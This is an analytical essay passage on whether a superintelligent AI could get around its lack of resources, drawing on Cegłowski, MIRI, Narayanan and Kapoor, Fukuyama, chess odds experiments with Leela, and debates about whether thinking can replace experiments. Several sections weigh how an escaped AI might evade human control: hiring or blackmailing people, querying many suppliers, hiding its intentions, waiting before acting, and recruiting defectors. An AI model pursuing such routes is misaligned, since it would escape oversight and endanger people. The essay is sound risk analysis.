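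### The cat and the emus

Even a mind with all of humanity's knowledge needs some way of affecting what others do. The web developer Maciej Cegłowski illustrates this in a comic talk, *Superintelligence* (Idle Words, 2016). He asks how the physicist Stephen Hawking, who was almost completely paralysed, would get his cat into a carrier. Hawking could study feline psychology for his whole career and still fail to talk the cat into it. An AI on a server would have the same problem, because without a body it would have to get what it wanted by talking. Einstein could try to force the cat in, but he would be using his muscles rather than his intelligence, and he might still fail.

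Cegłowski's third example is Australia's attempt in the 1930s to reduce its emu population with soldiers and machine guns. The emus scattered, avoided open battle and defeated the army.

However well Hawking understands the cat, none of the actions open to him will move it. More intelligence would help him only if it let him find an action he had missed, and there may not be one.

MIRI's *Response to Cegłowski on superintelligence* (2017) replies that Hawking could hire someone online to put the cat in the carrier, just as an AI could hire people to act for it. People are also much easier to influence than cats, because they respond to arguments, wages and blackmail. Given enough time, Hawking could also train the cat with rewards. *AGI Analogies* suggests using a laser pointer, because even a cat determined not to move would chase the dot, and no other cat would have thought of this trick.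 People may have similar weaknesses that no human has thought of exploiting, though the cat example is not much evidence that they do.

The analogy with cats fails in two ways. Hawking could hire help because he had money, a legal identity and a good reputation, which an escaped AI would first have to acquire or fake. People who suspect an AI can also call the police or switch off the server, whereas a cat that suspects its owner can only hide.

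The 1932 emu campaign is a poor example of intelligence failing, because little was at stake and it involved only a handful of soldiers with two machine guns. Bounties paid to local hunters later proved much more effective. MIRI argues that repeated contests favour the cleverer side, and notes that people used to fight rats with clubs and now use traps, poison and birth control. A lack of leverage may therefore only delay a planner that can keep trying. The Australian government could try something else after its first attempt failed, but an AI might not get a second attempt if people had caught it once.

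### Refusing to hand over power

In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor base their case on people's ability to decide in advance what a machine may do. They divide the route to disaster into two steps. First, rising capability gives AI systems more power, and then that power leads to a loss of human control. They say people who worry about superintelligence assume that nobody can prevent the first step, and so concentrate on giving powerful systems the right goals. Narayanan and Kapoor expect capability to keep rising indefinitely, but they think society can prevent this from giving AI systems more power.

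Organisations normally let a system make important decisions only after it has proved reliable at less important ones. Suppose someone tells a robot to fetch paperclips from a shop as quickly as possible, and it ignores traffic laws or tries to steal the paperclips. Its owners would shut it down and redesign it long before anyone put it in charge of a factory. Engineers can also give each program access only to what its task requires, a principle known as *least privilege*. They can monitor what it does and install circuit breakers that stop it automatically when it crosses a safety threshold. Narayanan and Kapoor expect companies to do much of this voluntarily, because a poorly controlled AI would make too many mistakes to be worth using.

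Grace adds that people's power depends heavily on whether others employ them, pay them and treat them as citizens. When an AI writes advertisements for a company, the company normally keeps the money. The AI might slip in a few phrases that serve its own goals, but acquiring resources such as a factory this way would be slow.

In a later guide to their argument, published in their newsletter AI as Normal Technology, Narayanan and Kapoor say that many limits on AI's power "are (and should be)" outside the system. An AI therefore can't remove them by improving its own design. The words "and should be" make the argument partly a recommendation. The protection disappears if companies give their systems bank accounts and wide permissions.

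An AI could also use persuasion to get past the restrictions. Narayanan and Kapoor predicted in 2025 that AI would not do much better than trained people at persuading others to act against their own interests. They criticised existing tests because participants had too little at stake. In one, participants were asked to give a £20 bonus to charity, which people often do willingly. They made the same prediction about forecasting political events such as elections, where they think teams of trained people using simple tools already do nearly as well as the available information allows.

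The blogger Scott Alexander, a co-author of the scenario *AI 2027*, replied that there was no reason for evolution to have given humans the best possible forecasting ability. Narayanan and Kapoor answered that human ability isn't fixed by biology, because it includes the tools people use, and those tools now include AI, so the proper comparison is between an AI and people using AI. This is reasonable as long as those people's AI systems serve their interests, which Yudkowsky and Soares doubt.

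Even if the prediction about persuasion is true, it may not protect us much. An AI with money often wouldn't need anyone to act against their own interests. A company that rents servers to a paying customer is just doing its normal business. And for many purchases, the AI needs only one supplier to agree. If each supplier independently has a 1 per cent chance of accepting, an AI that asks 500 of them has a better than 99 per cent chance of finding one. Refusals protect us much better when the suppliers who refuse also report the request to the authorities. If another 1 per cent do so, the first report is as likely to come before the first acceptance as after it.

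Withholding power from an AI therefore limits it only while enough people cooperate. Narayanan and Kapoor expect a constant temptation to let AI do larger tasks from start to finish without human checks, and they leave military AI out of their analysis. In the guide they admit that their whole thesis might be wrong, and that this is more likely if AI systems learn to improve themselves repeatedly. One critic, oliviahelens, partly agrees with them in *AI is Not Normal Technology*. She thinks they are probably closer to right than wrong if the question is whether the labour market will be unrecognisable by 2035. But she objects that this is the wrong question, because AI may still change what it means to be human more than any earlier technology did.

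### Suppliers, vetoes and city water

Even an AI with servers, money and a few willing helpers still has to get something built. In *Superintelligence Isn't Enough*, the political scientist Francis Fukuyama assumes for the sake of argument that machines will become more intelligent than people in some respects, but doubts that explosive economic growth would follow. He thinks the main constraint on growth is the difficulty of making real objects, because humanity already has more brainpower than ever. A machine might design a better mousetrap, but making one takes capabilities that the machine doesn't control. Designers also improve products through trial and error, and Fukuyama believes that no amount of intelligence could replace this with simulation. His objection is close to the writer Kevin Kelly's criticism of "thinkism".

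Fukuyama also thinks that software has given people the wrong idea of how fast things can grow. Google and Meta became very large quickly because software is easy to copy and they didn't have to build much that was new apart from data centres. Companies that make physical goods run into diminishing returns much sooner. He finds it remarkable that Tesla grew so large by making cars.

These difficulties add up in the motor factory. It needs copper wire, magnets, bearings and steel, and each supplier depends on suppliers of its own. If the first motor needs 100 parts, and each independently has a 99 per cent chance of arriving on time, the chance that they all do is about 37 per cent. A good planner would order early, keep spares and find a second source for the parts most likely to be late. These precautions would shorten any delay, but most cost money.

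Fukuyama's most persuasive example is political. An engineer at a leading AI company suggested that AI would soon be able to provide clean drinking water to struggling cities in poor countries. Fukuyama replies that everyone already knows what a good water system looks like. Residents don't want to pay more for water, unionised workers fear losing their jobs to automation, businesses object to having the streets dug up, and the finance minister has other priorities. In many places armed gangs buy water where it is cheap, resell it at extortionate prices, and will use violence to protect the trade. A superintelligent machine might understand all this, he says, but would have "no way of overcoming" it.

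That conclusion is too strong. Many cities have built water systems despite opposition, usually through a mix of compensation, bargaining and political pressure, and a superintelligence would by definition be good at bargaining. If five groups can each block a project, and each independently has a 70 per cent chance of agreeing, the project has a 17 per cent chance of going ahead. If better proposals raise each group's chance to 90 per cent, the project's chance rises to 59 per cent. A reader of Fukuyama's essay made the related point that angry citizens can force governments to act and that investors who see a profit speed up change.

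Still, someone has to provide the compensation, and a secretive AI can't easily negotiate with a trade union. A project that needs everyone's agreement is much harder for it than a purchase that needs one willing seller. Farrell and Shalizi (2026), in *AI as Social Technology*, criticise writers who treat advanced AI as a universal solvent for human institutions. Fukuyama's city illustrates their point, because its institutions consist largely of people with different interests, who would disagree even with perfect information.

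Supply chains and vetoes usually cause delays, whose length depends on money and on other people. Fukuyama also describes a more permanent limit. He argues that the planet doesn't have the resources for eight billion people to live as Americans do, and that at 10 per cent annual growth the large economies would soon run out of land, water and energy. This may matter for the world economy, but even a thousand motor factories would come nowhere near using up the planet's copper.

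Yudkowsky accepts that physics limits any mind, which can't expand faster than light and must stop growing when it runs out of atoms and usable energy. He adds that a limit can be far too high to protect anyone, just as a supernova isn't infinitely hot but would still kill you. He also suggests that an AI with its own molecular machinery would hardly need the human economy. Such an AI would avoid nearly all of Fukuyama's obstacles, provided it could first get the molecules made and working.

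### What nobody can predict

Long plans also depend on guesses about the future, and some of these don't improve much with intelligence. Heninger bases this argument on chaos theory in *Superintelligence is not omniscience*. In a *chaotic* system, small uncertainties grow exponentially, so two almost identical starting points soon lead to very different outcomes. Weather simulations, for example, are fairly accurate for a few days, but after about ten days they are less accurate than a guess based on the local climate.

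Suppose an error doubles in size every $T$ days. If the first measurement is wrong by $\delta$, and the forecast becomes useless once it is wrong by $\Delta$, the forecast lasts for

$$t = T \log_2\!\left(\frac{\Delta}{\delta}\right)\ \text{days}.$$

If errors double every day, measuring a thousand times more accurately adds only about ten days to the forecast, and measuring a million times more accurately adds about twenty. Better instruments and faster computers therefore help less and less. They can't remove the problem, because quantum physics rules out perfectly precise measurements, and a chaotic system can magnify atomic-scale uncertainty until it affects things we can see.

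Heninger thinks that chaos in the brain probably makes some important human behaviour unpredictable too. If so, even a superintelligence would find it hard to control someone precisely over a long period, because it couldn't know how they would react to everything it said. He acknowledges that although individual neurons can behave chaotically, nobody knows whether the brain as a whole mostly does. He also notes that people can often predict averages when single events are unpredictable, as insurers do with car accidents, and he accepts that machines have plenty of room to outperform people in many tasks.

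Several readers replied that a planner doesn't need to predict everything. A good pinball player can't calculate where the ball will be in a minute, but keeps it in the parts of the table where the flippers can control it. One reader wrote that a superintelligence would likewise make plans that don't rely on predicting unpredictable things. Another argued that chaotic systems are easy to steer, because a tiny push can have a large effect later. Such steering works only if the planner can keep watching and correcting. A third reader pointed out that opponents who react faster can cancel out the planner's pushes, even if they are less intelligent.

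So chaos permanently limits both forecasts and plans, but it limits plans much less. MIRI's *Davis on AI capability and motivation* makes the same concession more generally, arguing that an AI need not be all-powerful to have a decisive advantage over people, since humans have one over chimpanzees and are far from all-powerful.

The readers' reply leaves out the cost of plans that work whatever happens. A manufacturer that can't predict which machine will break keeps spare parts for all of them, and one that can't predict next year's sales keeps cash in the bank. These precautions reduce the need for prediction, but the planner has to own more than it expects to use. An AI with only enough money for one month's server rent would have to rely on its forecasts much more than a large company does.

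## Chess games in which the stronger player starts with fewer pieces

Nobody can yet test how a superintelligence would cope with scarce means, but chess allows a small-scale version of the test. A stronger player can make a game closer by removing some of their own pieces before the first move, a handicap called *material odds*. At queen odds, for example, the stronger player starts without a queen. Chess programs are now far better than any person, so their games against people at material odds give an idea of how much skill a missing piece is worth.

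Players usually count a pawn as 1 point of material, a knight or bishop as 3, a rook as 5 and a queen as 9, which gives each side 39 points at the start. They measure skill by *Elo rating*. If players A and B have ratings $R_A$ and $R_B$, then A's expected score, counting a win as 1 and a draw as a half, is

$$E_A = \frac{1}{1+10^{(R_B-R_A)/400}}.$$

An amateur rated 1,100 is 2,449 points behind a program rated 3,549, so the Elo formula gives the amateur an expected score of about 1 in 1.3 million. The formula is unreliable for such large gaps, but in practice the amateur will never win on equal terms.

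### An amateur against Stockfish

In *When do "brains beat brawn" in Chess?*, the blogger titotal tried to find out how many pieces would make up for that gap. An online calculator estimated titotal's rating at about 1,100. Titotal played against Stockfish 14, rated about 3,549, at the chess site Lichess's highest level, which gave it one second to think.

| Removed from Stockfish's side | Points | titotal's results | Win rate | Rating needed to do as well without the handicap |
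|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knight | 3 | Lost all of a few games | 0% | not estimated |
| Rook | 5 | First draw after about 20 games, first win about 30 games later | about 2% | about 2,750 |
| Two bishops | 6 | Lost, won, lost, won | about 50% | about 3,549 |
| Queen | 9 | Lost 1 game in 10 | about 90% | about 3,900 |

The last column gives titotal's own estimates. The rook estimate looks slightly low, since a 2 per cent score corresponds to about 2,870 by the formula. In these games, an extra queen was worth about as much to an amateur as 2,800 rating points.

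titotal beat Stockfish by avoiding risks and exchanging pieces at every opportunity. At queen odds, the amateur starts with 39 points of material to Stockfish's 30, which is 30 per cent more. Once both sides have lost all their knights and bishops, the amateur has 27 points to 18, or 50 per cent more, and Stockfish has fewer pieces left to set traps with.

An extra rook is worth only one point less than two extra bishops, but the games with the extra rook were much harder for titotal to win. A rook starts in the corner and usually does little until late in the game, so titotal had to play the opening on nearly equal terms. By the time the extra rook came into play, Stockfish had usually won back most of the difference. People defending themselves against a hostile AI could have a similar problem if most of their resources took months to mobilise.

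Extra pieces are also worth more to players who know how to use them, so a given piece does not offset the same rating gap for every player. As a child, titotal often lost to a father who played without his queen and was far weaker than Stockfish. titotal quotes the grandmaster Larry Kaufman, who put the value of a knight at about 1,000 rating points when the weaker player is an international master (the title below grandmaster), about 600 for a player rated 1,800, and perhaps 50 for an average eight-year-old.

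titotal was replying to Robert Miles, who makes videos about AI safety. Miles had compared people fighting a superhuman AI to an amateur playing a grandmaster, and argued that there was no point in going into the details because you can't expect to beat a superior opponent. By the same reasoning, titotal points out, Stockfish should have won without its queen. titotal concludes that there is always some imbalance of resources that no amount of intelligence can overcome.

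That conclusion is hard to deny, but we can't learn much from the experiment about how large the imbalance has to be, because it had one player and few games. Nine wins in ten are compatible with a true win rate of anything from about 55 per cent to nearly 100, and two wins in four with almost any rate. At rook odds, titotal needed about fifty games to win once, and people facing a hostile AI might not be able to try again after a defeat.

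The experiment's most serious weakness is that Stockfish wasn't built to play from behind. It chooses moves as if its opponent will find the best replies. Against perfect replies, a side without a queen loses whatever it does, so Stockfish does little to favour the moves an amateur would find most confusing. It will also make exchanges that simplify the amateur's job. The experiment therefore measured how well skill at ordinary chess carries over to games started with fewer pieces than the opponent, and a program trained on such games might do much better.

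### Programs that practised with fewer pieces

Volunteers working on Leela Chess Zero, an open-source chess program, have since built such programs, called the Leela odds bots. They started with a setting called *contempt*, which makes the program choose moves on the assumption that its opponent's replies will be weaker. *The Leela Piece Odds Challenge* (Leela Chess Zero, 2024) reports that the quality of play fell quickly as more pieces were removed. With a bishop missing, the program sometimes played as if the bishop were still on the board.

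The volunteers then trained neural networks on games that began with the handicap. *One million games by LeelaOddsBots* describes these networks as much stronger than Leela with contempt alone. A commenter on *Some data from LeelaPieceOdds* says the training opponents were programs that imitate human players, which would have let the networks learn where people make mistakes.

The way the program searches for moves also mattered. *Search-contempt* (Joshi, 2025) tested Leela at queen odds against a fixed opponent. With an ordinary search, Leela won 23 per cent of games when it examined 100 positions per move, 35 per cent at 800, but only 25 per cent at 20,000. A deep search finds the opponent's best reply to every trap, so the program rejects traps that a weaker opponent would have fallen into.

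Joshi changed the search so that it stops improving its prediction of the opponent's reply after a few looks at a position, but keeps improving the program's own moves. The program therefore plans against an opponent who sees less than it does. With this method it won 58 per cent of games at 800 positions and 82 per cent at 20,000. If we treat these win rates as expected scores, the gain at 20,000 positions is about 450 rating points. Against people online, the gain was about 150 points.

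The improved bots have played many of the world's best players. Kaufman (2025), in *Hikaru completes trilogy with Leela*, reports three matches against Hikaru Nakamura, one of the strongest players at fast chess. Fast chess includes bullet, in which each player has about a minute for the whole game, and blitz, in which each has a few minutes. Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Tournament in Jerusalem* (2025) covers slower games against club players and masters, as well as fast games against top grandmasters. Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Challenges on Lichess* (2026) describes a contest that offered $300 to the first titled player to come out ahead over 30 games, with Leela playing without its queen and the human without a knight.

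| Opponent | Leela's handicap | Speed | Leela's result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nakamura | Knight | Blitz | Won 14–2 |
| Nakamura | Rook | Blitz | Won 9.5–4.5 |
| Nakamura | Queen | Bullet | Drew the match |
| Grandmasters in the world top 50 | Rook | Blitz | 39 wins, 11 draws, 9 losses |
| Players in Jerusalem, average rating 2,166 | Rook | 90 minutes each, plus 30 seconds a move | 18 wins, 8 draws, 5 losses |
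| Jeffery Xiong, grandmaster | Queen for a knight | Blitz | Lost 14–20 |

The Jerusalem games are the best evidence, because the players met at a club, had time to think and could win money. Leela still played at blitz speed, on a home computer that ran up to 12 games at once. Each player's accuracy score measured how closely their moves matched a strong engine's choices. Nobody beat Leela at rook odds with a score below 97 per cent, and some players lost with scores above 90 per cent.

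Results from casual online games probably overstate Leela's strength. *Some data from LeelaPieceOdds* suggests that people who start to win often stop or move to a smaller handicap, while people who are losing keep trying. Players also tend to copy Leela's fast pace, which makes them play worse.

### How far training moved the exchange rate

Applying the formula to titotal's results suggests that Stockfish would be an even match for a human rated about 1,780 when it plays without a rook and about 720 when it plays without a queen. Leela Chess Zero gives a rating of about 2,400 for Leela without a rook in slow games. It also reports that the bot performed at between 2,000 and 2,700 without a queen, depending on the speed of the game. Training for the handicap therefore seems to have added roughly 600 points at rook odds and more than 1,000 at queen odds.

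The number of rating points lost with each further missing piece also fell. On these figures, Stockfish loses about 1,060 points when it starts without a queen instead of without a rook. The Leela Chess Zero project estimates that its bot loses about 70 rating points for each point of material, or about 310 for the same change. These comparisons are rough, since the Stockfish figures come from one amateur and the games differed in speed and rating scale, but those problems alone can't explain such a large difference.

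When the forum LessWrong later reviewed *When do brains beat brawn in chess?*, one reviewer wrote that Leela had "severely undermined" the main result. Another credited readers with guessing early on that a program like Leela was possible. Those readers thought Stockfish was playing below its potential because it had no training in positions where it started without a queen and because it didn't try to exploit weak play. The reviewer couldn't tell which reason mattered more. Joshi's experiment suggests that exploiting weak play matters a good deal, because changing the search alone more than tripled the win rate at 20,000 positions.

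titotal's broader point survives, because even Leela has a limit. Xiong reached it at queen-for-knight odds, although several other grandmasters tried the challenge and failed. With a larger handicap, a beginner can reach it. One commenter on *Some data from LeelaPieceOdds* had played about 15 ordinary games of chess, and beat Leela after about nine attempts when it started without its bishops and knights. By the endgame, Leela had so few possible moves that the beginner could check each one for danger. Skill can replace missing pieces only while there are enough pieces left to do something clever with.

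The limit also depends on how long people have to think. The Leela Chess Zero project estimates that at rook odds, strong human players perform about 600 rating points better in slow games than in blitz, compared with about 500 in ordinary chess. Time is therefore another resource, and it helps the side ahead on material. In a real conflict, an AI would gain from forcing people to decide quickly, while people would benefit if they could delay it.

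### What a chessboard leaves out

Chess players can hide their intentions but not their moves. An AI might hide both. The chess comparison leaves this out, which favours the resource objection, because the weaker side needs secrecy more. A reader of titotal's post argued that no superintelligence would let people discover there was a fight until it was sure of winning. People can use secrecy too, for example by monitoring an AI without telling it, but they are less likely to know they need to.

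Chess pieces also never change sides. In a real conflict, an AI could look for allies among the people opposing it, and titotal accepts that defections would tend to help the more intelligent side. Because chess leaves out recruitment, it also favours the resource objection in this respect, though probably by less, since people can offer potential allies far more than an AI with no money can.

Leela starts in a bad position and has to play on immediately, but an AI could behave well for years and act only when its chances had improved. Chess leaves out this option to wait, which favours the resource objection if the AI loses little by waiting. If waiting means paying rent every month or being replaced by a newer model, a chess game may make the AI's position look better than it is.

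The most important thing chess leaves out is reinforcements from outside. Material falls during a game, except when a pawn crosses the board and becomes a stronger piece. The games therefore test whether skill lets a player manage with less, but they can't test bootstrapping. This means they understate the prospects of an AI that could grow quickly and unnoticed. But people can bring in reinforcements too, and their lead at the start may be much larger than a queen. Stockfish without its queen still had 30 points of material against 39, while a newly escaped AI might have one rented server against the world's armies and power stations.

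Chess also guarantees some things to the side with fewer pieces, which favours the "do more with less" argument. Leela always gets its turn, every legal move works, and nobody can end the game by switching off the computer. Its networks could learn to play without a queen through huge numbers of training games, in which losing did no harm. If an AI has to learn by dealing with real suppliers, banks and police forces, each mistake could cost it money or expose it.

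## Scientific work: how far thinking can replace experiments

Leela's networks could train on huge numbers of games because a computer can play a game of chess in moments, but a biologist testing whether a drug shrinks tumours has to wait to see how the tumours respond. An AI that could work out the answer instead would need fewer laboratories, less material and less time, so science is probably the most important field in which to ask how far thinking can replace other means.

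### Kelly's case against "thinkism"

The best-known argument that thinking cannot replace experiments is Kevin Kelly's 2008 essay *Thinkism*, published on his blog, The Technium. Kelly supposes that an AI smarter than any human appears one day in 2045, and predicts that not much will happen the next day. He was replying to forecasts in which such an AI solves protein folding within hours and has working nanotechnology within days, much as in Yudkowsky's 2006 sketch. Kelly thinks the forecasters confuse intelligence with work. He calls the belief that intelligence alone can solve problems "thinkism".

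Kelly's main example is ageing. He argues that nobody could discover how cells age by reading every published paper, because much of the necessary data doesn't exist yet. Collecting it takes experiments on living things, which grow at their own pace. Other experiments need enormous apparatus, and even physicists a thousand times cleverer than today's would learn nothing new about subatomic particles without a collider. Simulations don't avoid the problem, because scientists have to check a simulated cell against real ones. Kelly still expects a superhuman AI to speed up science and ask questions no human would think of.

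He is right that thinking can't create measurements, but he may underestimate how much people have missed in the ones they already have. In a case described in Google DeepMind's *Conjecture Machines* (2026), the microbiologist José Penadés and his team at Imperial College London had spent most of a decade working out how certain bacteria acquire resistance to antibiotics. Before they published the answer, Penadés described the problem to Co-Scientist, Google DeepMind's AI system for generating hypotheses. Within two days it produced five ranked explanations, with the team's own at the top. Co-Scientist already had enough information to rank the right answer first, but nobody would have known it was right without the team's experiments.

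### The shopping trip

Yudkowsky and Soares replied to this kind of objection in 2025 in *Won't AIs be limited by their ability to design and run experiments?*, an online supplement to their book. They agree that minds a thousand times as fast as ours wouldn't produce technology a thousand times as fast, and they use a trip to the grocer's to explain why. The trip takes three hours, two on horseback and one in the shop. A car ten times as fast as the horse cuts the travel to 12 minutes, but the shopping still takes an hour, so the whole trip is only 2.5 times as fast. Even instant travel would make it only three times as fast.

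The travelling stands for thinking and the hour in the shop for experiments. Suppose thinking takes a share $p$ of a project's time and becomes $s$ times as fast, while experiments take the rest and finish $h$ times as fast. The whole project then becomes

$$\frac{1}{\dfrac{p}{s}+\dfrac{1-p}{h}}$$

times as fast. With $h$ fixed at 1, this is Amdahl's law, a standard result in engineering. Blekhman, in *Why AI will not speed up science (yet)*, applies it to research. If reading papers and forming hypotheses take 5 per cent of a project's time, doing them a hundred times as fast shortens the project by less than 5 per cent.

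Yudkowsky and Soares deny that $h$ has to stay at 1. If the shopper also thinks to write the list in the order of the shelves, which halves the hour in the shop, the trip takes 0.7 hours and is about 4.3 times as fast as it was on horseback. In Blekhman's project, halving the time spent on everything else would make the whole project about 2.1 times as fast. Improving the thinking alone could achieve far less, so once thinking is fast, it is most useful for finding ways to need less of everything else.

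Some scientists already seem to be producing hypotheses faster than they can test them. Hall's *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments* reports a survey of 637 scientists by Google, Google DeepMind and MIT, released in September 2026. About 44 per cent said that their main bottleneck had moved downstream over the past two years, to stages such as experiments and data collection, and 41 per cent said that their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown. The survey may have included too many frequent users of AI, but we'd expect a growing backlog if AI makes ideas easier to produce and leaves $h$ near 1.

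### Six ways to need fewer experiments

Yudkowsky and Soares list six ways in which thought could raise $h$. The one that requires the fewest resources is to think harder about old data, which may already contain the answer.

A planner can also look for a quicker test that is just as reliable. Suppose the AI with the motor factory needs to know whether the insulation in its motors will last ten years. An engineering rule of thumb says that insulation ages twice as fast for every 10 degrees of extra heat, so a motor that runs 60 degrees hotter than normal should age ten years in about eight weeks. The rule works only while the extra heat causes the same kind of damage as normal aging. Engineers know roughly where it works because they have compared its predictions with motors that aged slowly.

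Many quick but unreliable tests can replace one slow, reliable test. If a test gives the right answer 70 per cent of the time, the majority verdict of 25 independent tests is right about 98 per cent of the time. To run them all at once, the planner needs 25 sets of equipment. The method also fails if the tests share a fault, such as a badly calibrated thermometer.

Combining tests can save equipment as well as time. Suppose a chemist knows that exactly one of 1,000 samples is contaminated. Testing them one at a time could take 999 tests. Instead, the chemist can number the samples in binary, which takes ten digits, and prepare ten mixtures. The first mixture contains a drop of every sample whose first digit is 1, the second a drop of every sample whose second digit is 1, and so on. Each positive result means that the contaminated sample has a 1 in that position, and each negative result means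 it has a 0. Ten tests are therefore enough to identify the sample, and they can all run at the same time. Planning has cut the maximum number of tests about a hundredfold. Yudkowsky and Soares expect a very fast mind to go much further, combining tests in such complicated ways that interpreting the results would take a great deal of thinking.

Their fifth way is better apparatus. They suggest that an AI might order a single bacterium that could make many drugs, rather than order each drug from a laboratory separately. That would save a lot of time once the bacterium existed, but developing it would be a research project with its own failed experiments.

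Finally, a designer can skip the test and build something that works whichever theory is true. Yudkowsky and Soares cite the GPS satellites, which they say carried one clock programmed with Einstein's theory and one without. The actual history is slightly different but illustrates the same point. A test satellite launched in 1977 had a correction for relativity that engineers could switch on from the ground. They left it off for about three weeks, found that the clock gained time at a rate within 1 per cent of Einstein's prediction, and switched it on. Such a design helps only if the designer thought of the true theory, and it usually needs extra parts.

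Three of the six methods save time but require more resources. Parallel tests need more equipment, new apparatus needs investment, and designs that suit several theories need spare parts. A well-funded laboratory can use all six methods, while an AI on a rented server would depend mostly on old data, quicker tests and clever combinations.

Yudkowsky and Soares also point out that people already adjust to the cost of experiments. Programmers test their software constantly because testing costs almost nothing, whereas engineers who build space probes plan for years and fit as many experiments as they can into one launch. This shows that planning can replace tests in space, but the planning can still be expensive. NASA first hoped to launch the James Webb Space Telescope in 2007 for around \$1 billion, but it launched in December 2021 for about \$10 billion, after years of tests on the ground.

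### Einstein's old data

Yudkowsky and Soares's main historical example is general relativity. They say that the theory went eight years without a test on new data, and that the delay held up no real progress because careful thinkers could already tell the theory was right. But Einstein completed the theory in November 1915, and British astronomers tested it during the eclipse of May 1919, three and a half years later. The gap is eight years only if we count from 1911, when Einstein published an earlier prediction of how far the Sun's gravity bends starlight.

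In 1911, Einstein predicted how much the Sun's gravity bends starlight, but his figure was only half the correct value. A German expedition travelled to Russia to measure the bending during the 1914 eclipse, but war broke out before the eclipse took place. A successful measurement would have shown that his figure was wrong. Einstein later corrected it by working out the rest of his theory, without any new measurement of starlight, which makes this a clear example of thought replacing an experiment.

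But Einstein could check his theory against Mercury's orbit, which drifts faster than Newton's laws predict by 43 arcseconds a century, or about one hundredth of a degree. Astronomers had discovered this in the nineteenth century from records collected over generations, and Einstein's equations gave the right figure, so he didn't need new data. Kelly's examples are different if he is right that the crucial measurements of ageing don't exist.

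Yudkowsky and Soares add that a faster civilisation could have tested relativity sooner by observing black holes or flying clocks on satellites. That is true, but these tests would have required far better telescopes or space rockets, so they would have replaced one experiment with a more expensive one.

### Genomes, proteins and vaccines

The Human Genome Project is an example of people working on a bottleneck until they removed it. Yudkowsky and Soares note that it finished two years early and \$300 million under its \$3 billion budget, and they credit improved methods and equipment for a burst of progress in the "final two years". There was such a burst, but it came earlier. The project went from covering roughly a tenth of the genome to about 90 per cent in the 15 months or so before it announced a draft in June 2000, nearly three years before it finished in April 2003.

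Much of that acceleration came from buying machines. A new generation of automated sequencers went on sale in 1998. Celera, a private company that set out to beat the public project, bought about 300 at around \$300,000 each, or some \$90 million in total. In response, the public laboratories expanded using the same kind of machine, and the Wellcome Trust, a British charity, increased its funding.

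The project also depended on the ingenuity of people such as Jim Kent, a graduate student in California, who took about a month to write the program that assembled the public draft and ran it on 100 ordinary computers. His program and the sequencers would each have been of little use without the other, so nobody can neatly divide the credit between them. About 8 per cent of the genome remained unread in 2003, and scientists filled the gap only in 2022, with machines that could read much longer stretches of DNA. The project is therefore good evidence that clever people speed up slow steps when they can also spend a lot of money.

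AlphaFold can predict in minutes a protein structure that might take a laboratory months or years to measure, but it learned to do this from experiments. DeepMind trained it on about 170,000 structures that scientists had measured and deposited in a public archive since 1971. Repeating those measurements would cost about \$17 billion, at a common estimate of \$100,000 per structure. Thinking made that investment much more valuable, because by 2022 DeepMind had used AlphaFold to publish more than 200 million predicted structures, over a thousand for each measured one. AlphaFold also estimates how reliable each part of a prediction is, and Google DeepMind notes that these estimates show researchers when they should use another method.

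A modest number of experiments can sometimes replace a very large number of later ones. This supports Yudkowsky and Soares's argument, as long as someone has already collected the right kind of data. No comparable archive exists for most questions an AI might need to answer, such as which suppliers are honest.

Moderna's COVID-19 vaccine is the best recent example for Kelly's side. Scientists settled its design on 13 January 2020, two days after Chinese researchers released the virus's genetic sequence, so an AI that designed it instantly would have saved two days. The first volunteer received a dose on 16 March, and American regulators authorised the vaccine on 18 December, 340 days after the design was ready.

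Money saved much more time than that. Governments paid for factories to start making doses before the trial results were in. The final trial enrolled 30,000 people, and a larger one would have produced results sooner, because the researchers had to wait for enough volunteers to catch the disease. Part of the delay was due to regulators, who wouldn't have accepted a prediction in place of a trial, however good the prediction was. An AI designing a better motor wouldn't need a regulator to agree that the motor worked, but it would still have to find out whether it did.

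### Novices in the laboratory

A controlled trial can show how things would have gone with more or less thought, which historical cases can't. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes a trial in which the research group Active Site gave 153 people with very little laboratory experience five basic tasks in molecular biology. They worked alone for eight weeks, in 39 four-hour sessions. Active Site randomly assigned 77 of them to use the leading chatbots of mid-2025 as well as the internet, and the other 76 to use only the internet. The staff who judged the results didn't know who had used AI.

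Four of the 77 people with AI completed all three of the trial's core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it. AI seemed to help most with keeping human cells alive and growing. In that task, 69 per cent of the AI group succeeded, against 55 per cent of the others, a difference that chance could just about explain. The AI group also succeeded about six days sooner. The researchers tracked 22 steps across the tasks, and at 21 of them a larger share of the AI group got that far.

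The AI group placed its first orders of materials for assembling DNA sooner than the other group, but no more accurately, because the chatbots often recommended the wrong materials. Both groups rated YouTube as more useful than any single chatbot, perhaps because many laboratory skills are easier to show than to describe.

Hong and colleagues pooled the tasks and estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. That range is consistent with a useful gain or none, but probably rules out a very large one. The trial also had less statistical power than planned, because so few people finished. If AI had doubled the odds of completing the core tasks, the trial would have had only about a 36 per cent chance of detecting it.

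Most experts hadn't expected this. Forecasters had predicted that 27 per cent of the AI group and 12 per cent of the others would finish. One of the researchers who ran the trial wrote in a METR post (2026) that OpenAI's o3 model had already beaten 94 per cent of specialists at troubleshooting questions in their own fields. Novices gain much more from AI when they can do the whole task on a screen. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), AI raised their accuracy from about 5 per cent to over 17 per cent.

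Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), in *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, reread the chat transcripts and laboratory notebooks and found that many of the novices' plans were bad, so poor execution does not explain all the failures. Of the 77 people with AI, 60 requested materials for the DNA task. The original analysis counted 56 of them as having requested the right ones, but many had ordered several options and then used the wrong ones. Only 29 used a workable method and combination of materials in their last attempt, and 12 of those succeeded.

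The success rate for people with a workable plan was therefore as high as 41 per cent, about twice what the original count implied. Rodriguez and colleagues add that 2026 models no longer make several of the mistakes they found, so a repeat of the trial might find a larger benefit. Better thinking would have prevented some of the failures. But 17 of the 29 people with a workable plan still failed, and they were probably more careful than average. Active Site also supplied the building, equipment and materials, so participants did not face the problems that come first in the resource objection.

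### Models that choose the experiments

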